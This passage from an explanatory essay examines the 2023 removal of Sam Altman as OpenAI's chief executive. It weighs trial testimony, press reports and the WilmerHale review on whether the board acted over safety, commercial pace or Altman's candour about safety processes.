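She returned to the subject at a Bloomberg conference in June 2026. A Chinese account of Bloomberg's report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), paraphrased her as saying that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if Altman had not come back. In the remarks it quoted, she said she felt she had to act quickly and that the company would probably have broken up if she had not. The Next Web's *Mira Murati resurfaces after 18 months with a warning about AI governance* similarly reported her view that it would have "imploded" without her involvement. The two versions differ little, because she was working to bring Altman back. Both concern the consequences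 of removing him, and she did not retract anything she had said about his honesty.

The same account reported a less flattering description by Toner, who testified that Murati had been waiting to see how things would turn out without realising that she was the one who would decide it. Toner had reason to resent Murati, whose support for Altman helped to defeat the board.

### Altman's answers

When Altman testified, Musk's lawyer Molo told him that Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley had all said under oath that he lied to, misled or deceived them. Altman replied that he was not aware of what they had said, but did not agree. The Mendocino Voice reported that he did not accept that the old board had fired him for lying, and blamed miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he said, in the CNN report that Wang included. He called the events of 2023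 an "incredible betrayal".

Altman conceded very little. When Molo asked whether he always told the truth, he said, "I'm sure there are some times in my life when I did not", according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). Almost any honest witness would have to say the same. Altman also agreed that he had heard people call him a liar. His lawyers later complained in a brief that Molo had produced "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations", Tech Brew reported.

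Misunderstanding could explain some of the episodes, but it is a weak explanation for all of them, because three directors and the chief technology officer described similar problems from different positions. Toner's complaint was that Altman could always explain each incident away. But many of Molo's questions were about whether Altman was trustworthy in general, which he could answer with general denials. They did little to establish what he had told the board on any particular day.

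Farrow and Marantz, who interviewed more than a hundred people close to Altman, suggested a less sinister motive than the Post did. They found no single damning incident. In WNYC Studios' radio interview *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Farrow said that Altman tends to tell different groups possibly conflicting things, so that each feels he shares its concerns. Altman had talked to him about being a people pleaser. If Farrow is right, Altman may have misled the directors for the same reason he misled his executives, without planning to escape the board's control. The board could not have supervised him properly in either case. Dwoskin and Tiku's source said that Altman was trying to avoid checks, but the evidence of that intent is thinner and consists mainly of the campaign against Toner and the disputed talks over a new board.

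Molo also asked Altman, who is now chief executive of both the nonprofit foundation and the business it oversees, whether he would fire himself if he misbehaved. "I have no present intent of doing so," Altman said. The question was partly rhetorical, since the foundation's board, chaired by Bret Taylor, would presumably make that decision.

Musk had sued Altman and OpenAI, accusing them of persuading him to give $38 million to a nonprofit that then became a business, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI chief Altman to take stand in Elon Musk trial* (2026). On 18 May 2026 the jury found that he had missed the legal deadline for such claims. It did not rule on whether Altman had been honest with the old board, so the verdict is not evidence for either side of that dispute.

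## Whether the dispute was over safety or commerce

Dwoskin and Tiku presented their explanation as a correction to "numerous news media reports" that had attributed the ouster to an ideological battle between safety and commercial interests. Their source close to the board said the vote was about checks on Altman's power. The Post had published one of those reports four days earlier, and Tiku was one of its three authors.

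### The 18 November explanation

De Vynck, Tiku and Verma (2023), in *Sam Altman’s ouster at OpenAI exposes growing rift in AI industry*, described a power struggle in which Altman was pushing to commercialise OpenAI's technology and Sutskever doubted the company's commitment to safety. The reporters attributed this to "people familiar with the matter", without saying how many there were or whose side they were on. Another unnamed person told them that some employees saw Altman's focus on consumer products and revenue as at odds with OpenAI's mission.

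The rest of their case was circumstantial. At OpenAI's first developer conference on 6 November, Altman had announced an app store for customised chatbots and a plan to share revenue with their builders. In a January interview with Forbes, D'Angelo had ruled out OpenAI ever joining the five biggest technology companies. Toner and McCauley worked for think tanks that took money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds efforts to prevent AI catastrophes. Toner also held a board seat that Open Philanthropy had originally gained by putting $30 million into OpenAI.

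These facts make it plausible that the directors cared about safety and didn't much want to run a technology giant. They don't show that anyone voted for that reason, and De Vynck and colleagues acknowledged that questions remained about what had prompted the decision. The safety explanation spread anyway. On the Monday, Fortune (2023) wrote in its newsletter that Sutskever had led the firing and had reportedly disagreed with Altman over AI safety.

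### The denials

The 18 November article also contained evidence against its explanation. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, wrote to staff that Saturday, after senior executives had spoken to the board, that the decision "was not made in response to malfeasance" or to anything in the company's financial, business, safety, or security and privacy practices. He called it "a breakdown in communication between Sam and the board". De Vynck and colleagues quoted the memo but did not try to reconcile it with the power struggle they described.

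Lightcap was not a director, so he was passing on what the directors had told him and his colleagues. He also had a business reason to reassure everyone, since customers would have worried about a safety failure. Even if the company's safety practices were sound, the directors could have thought it was moving too fast.

Emmett Shear, the board's second interim chief executive, wrote on X on 20 November that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. He said he had asked about the reasons before taking the job, and would not have accepted it without the board's support for commercialising OpenAI's models. But he was relying on the directors' word, and he reportedly threatened to resign that week unless they showed him evidence of wrongdoing.

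Toner, who had taken part in the vote, wrote after leaving the board that "we were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work" and that the decision concerned the board's ability to supervise the company. *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023) reports that she told The Wall Street Journal in December 2023 that the cause was a lack of trust, not AI safety, but declined to go into details.

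Toner's denial was also in her interest. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, had blamed the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'". Toner had ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that takes the risk of an AI catastrophe seriously. Yet part of the same interview seemed to support Khosla. An OpenAI lawyer had warned her that the firing might bring the company down, and that she would breach her duties if she did not resign. Toner maintained that even the company's destruction might "align with the mission". That helps explain why she refused to back down, but not why she voted to fire Altman.

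The directors' behaviour after the vote is mixed evidence. They were reportedly willing to take Altman back under a board that would supervise him, an odd offer if they mainly objected to his commercial strategy. But that same weekend, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the more safety-focused Anthropic, turned down a deal that could have merged it with OpenAI. The old board may have found Anthropic's approach to safety attractive, or it may just have needed someone to rescue OpenAI.

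A more dramatic safety explanation appeared on 22 November, when Reuters reported that OpenAI researchers had written to the board about a breakthrough before the ouster. The breakthrough concerned Q*, a project on mathematical and logical reasoning whose system could reportedly do grade-school mathematics. Hetzner reported that in 2024 Toner disputed the idea that a technical advance had frightened the directors. There is no good evidence that Q* caused the firing, though the researchers may well have been alarmed.

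### The WilmerHale review

The new board appointed a special committee, which hired the law firm WilmerHale on 8 December 2023 to investigate the ouster. The firm interviewed dozens of people, including members of the old board, and examined more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published the committee's summary of the findings. According to the summary, the old board's decision came from a collapse of trust between the directors and Altman, whose working relationship had broken down. It did not arise from "concerns regarding product safety or security, the pace of development", the company's finances, or its statements to investors, customers or business partners.

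The summary of WilmerHale's review is the most direct published evidence against the 18 November explanation, because it rejects both product safety and the pace of development as causes. But it does not rule out Altman's statements to the board as a cause. WilmerHale also concluded that the directors' 17 November announcement, which accused Altman of a lack of candour, accurately gave their reasons. The summary is therefore consistent with the directors having believed that Altman misled them, even about safety.

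The firm criticised the old board for acting quickly, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond to its concerns. It found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", which is not a finding that he had been honest. Taylor, the new chairman, told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith, OODA Loop (2024) reported. He said the breakdown in trust had involved Greg Brockman as well as Altman, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024). OpenAI announced the same day that Altman would rejoin the board.

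Outsiders cannot check the summary against a fuller account. OODA Loop wrote that OpenAI had not published the investigation report, implying that one existed. Farrow and Marantz found in 2026 that the investigation had produced no written report, although many employees and executives had expected one. In The Verge's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, Farrow said that WilmerHale had given its findings only in oral briefings. He contrasted this with the firm's investigations of the Enron and WorldCom scandals, which produced hundreds of published pages.

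It is also unclear who received the briefings. Farrow asked Altman whether anyone had been briefed besides the two directors overseeing the review, whom Farrow described as people Altman had helped install. Altman said he believed everyone who joined the board afterwards had been briefed. A person with direct knowledge told Farrow this was a lie, though Farrow allowed that Altman might have been misinformed.

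The summary's conclusion about pace agrees with what Toner had already said, and she had no reason to help the new board protect Altman. But there is no written report, so the public has only the committee's description of WilmerHale's findings. The committee belonged to a company that had just decided to keep its chief executive.

### What the directors were told about safety

Toner's explanation in a May 2024 podcast interview was more complicated than her denial the previous December. She said Altman had given the board "inaccurate information about the small number of formal safety processes" that OpenAI had. Without accurate information, the directors could not judge whether those processes worked.

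*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, another account published by DeepLearning.AI, gives an example from the winter of 2022. Altman told the board that OpenAI and Microsoft's joint safety committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to the then-unreleased GPT-4. Toner later learned that the committee had approved only one. Altman also did not tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval.

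The claim about the three enhancements is more serious than the one about the test in India because, if true, it means Altman told the board something false. He may not have known about the test, or may not have thought it important enough to report. Even if he did keep information from the board, the directors could have done more to inform themselves. Nathan Labenz, who tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release, later said he had told a board member that the directors needed to try the model themselves.

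### The GPT-4 Turbo review

The best-documented example concerns GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version of GPT-4 that Altman presented at the developer conference eleven days before the ouster. OpenAI's deployment safety board, which was separate from its board of directors, reviewed new models before release. Murati described what happened in her recorded testimony for *Musk v. Altman*.

Murati testified that Altman told her OpenAI's legal department had decided the model did not need to go through the safety board. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) reports that she answered "No" when a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth. She had checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and confirmed that he and Altman were saying different things. To be safe, she made sure the model went through the review.

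The reports of Murati's testimony don't identify the model. McCauley named GPT-4 Turbo in her own deposition, when she accused Altman of wrongly claiming that the legal department had waived the review. McCauley's account may not be independent of Murati's, since Murati had supplied much of the material in Sutskever's memo to the directors. Murati made the allegation under oath in her deposition, but it was not new at the trial. *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* noted that it had featured heavily in the New Yorker profile the month before.

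Molo, Musk's lawyer, contended that Altman had released the model without any safety review, and he asked an expert witness to assume this was true, The Mendocino Voice reported. Murati's account is stronger evidence because she was describing her own actions under oath. If she is right, Altman gave her false information about the review, but OpenAI did not skip it.

The expert, David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model was safe. Musk's side was paying him, and he was judging assumed facts, but his point also applies to Murati's version. Even if her intervention prevented any harm, the directors would have had reason to worry about a chief executive who gave false information about a safety check.

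Altman does not seem to have answered the allegation directly. Under cross-examination, he asked Molo to cite specific testimony and said he was unaware of some of the accusations, according to *Elon Musk Had ‘Hair-Raising’ Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids*. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) and Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported only general answers about his honesty. When The Verge asked him why the old board had lost trust in him, he said, "That will be a better question for them."

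Altman could have misunderstood Kwon, or repeated something a colleague had told him. Murati's testimony makes it likely that his statement was wrong, but is much weaker evidence that he knew it was. But she did not treat it as an isolated mistake. When asked whether Altman had been candid with her by the autumn of 2023, she replied "Not always" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*).

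Murati said her criticism of Altman was "completely management related", Peters reported, and she did not present this as a disagreement about safety policy. That seems to conflict with an earlier account in Fortune (2024), which said she had reportedly warned the board of "a race to the bottom on safety". She may have had both complaints. In the GPT-4 Turbo episode, at least, she objected that she could not rely on what Altman told her, in this case about a safety review.

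The trial did not examine whether OpenAI's models were dangerous. The judge stopped another of Musk's experts from discussing catastrophic risks and told the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety of AI", according to The Mendocino Voice.

### Pace and trust

"Safety" could refer to two disputes here. The directors might have thought OpenAI was building or selling AI too fast and wanted to slow it down. Or they might have accepted the pace but been unable to trust what Altman told them about the safeguards. De Vynck and colleagues described a dispute about pace. According to Shear, Toner and the WilmerHale summary, pace was not the reason. The episodes involving GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo are about whether the directors could trust Altman.

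Toner said in 2023 that the firing was not about AI safety, and in 2024 that Altman had misinformed the board about safety processes. These statements are consistent if her complaint was about the false information rather than safety itself. Lightcap's memo is harder to reconcile with her 2024 account. He ruled out anything "related to" safety practices, which is too broad if false information about those practices contributed to the vote. He may not have known about it.

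Commercial pressure could still have contributed to the loss of trust. A company that skips a review can release its product sooner, and GPT-4 Turbo was part of the commercial push that De Vynck and colleagues described. In a May 2024 article in The Economist, Toner and McCauley argued from their experience at OpenAI that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives", Hetzner reported. McCauley also testified that doubts about the board's oversight of the business were growing just as the stakes for AI safety were about to get "a lot higher", according to The Mendocino Voice. Both directors evidently thought commerce mattered, even if they did not fire Altman for being too commercial.

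The 22 November article gives good reason to reject the idea that the directors fired Altman to slow OpenAI down. It does not rule out a dispute over whether the directors could trust what he told them about safety, and Dwoskin and Tiku did not discuss this. They treated the wish for checks on Altman as an alternative to concern about safety, but at OpenAI the two went together, because the directors' job was to protect a safety mission and they needed accurate information from the chief executive to do it.

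Dwoskin and Tiku also attributed the firing to "allegations of self-interest" rather than ideology. This went further than their source, who had described an attempt to avoid checks. A chief executive might resist supervision for personal gain or because he sincerely believes he will serve the mission better without it.

The OpenAI Startup Fund is better evidence for the charge of self-interest. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* reports that directors were surprised to learn that Altman personally owned the $175 million fund, which meant OpenAI's investors would not share its profits. Altman said he did not benefit from it. If that is true, the directors' remaining complaint was that he had not told them he owned it, which is again about candour.

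The contrast between ideology and self-interest was therefore overstated. It is still unclear how much the safety episodes influenced the vote. The parts of Sutskever's memo that lawyers read aloud were mostly about how Altman treated his executives, and neither Toner nor McCauley is known to have ranked her reasons. The false statements about safety may have decided one director's vote, while another director may have seen them as only one more example of dishonesty.
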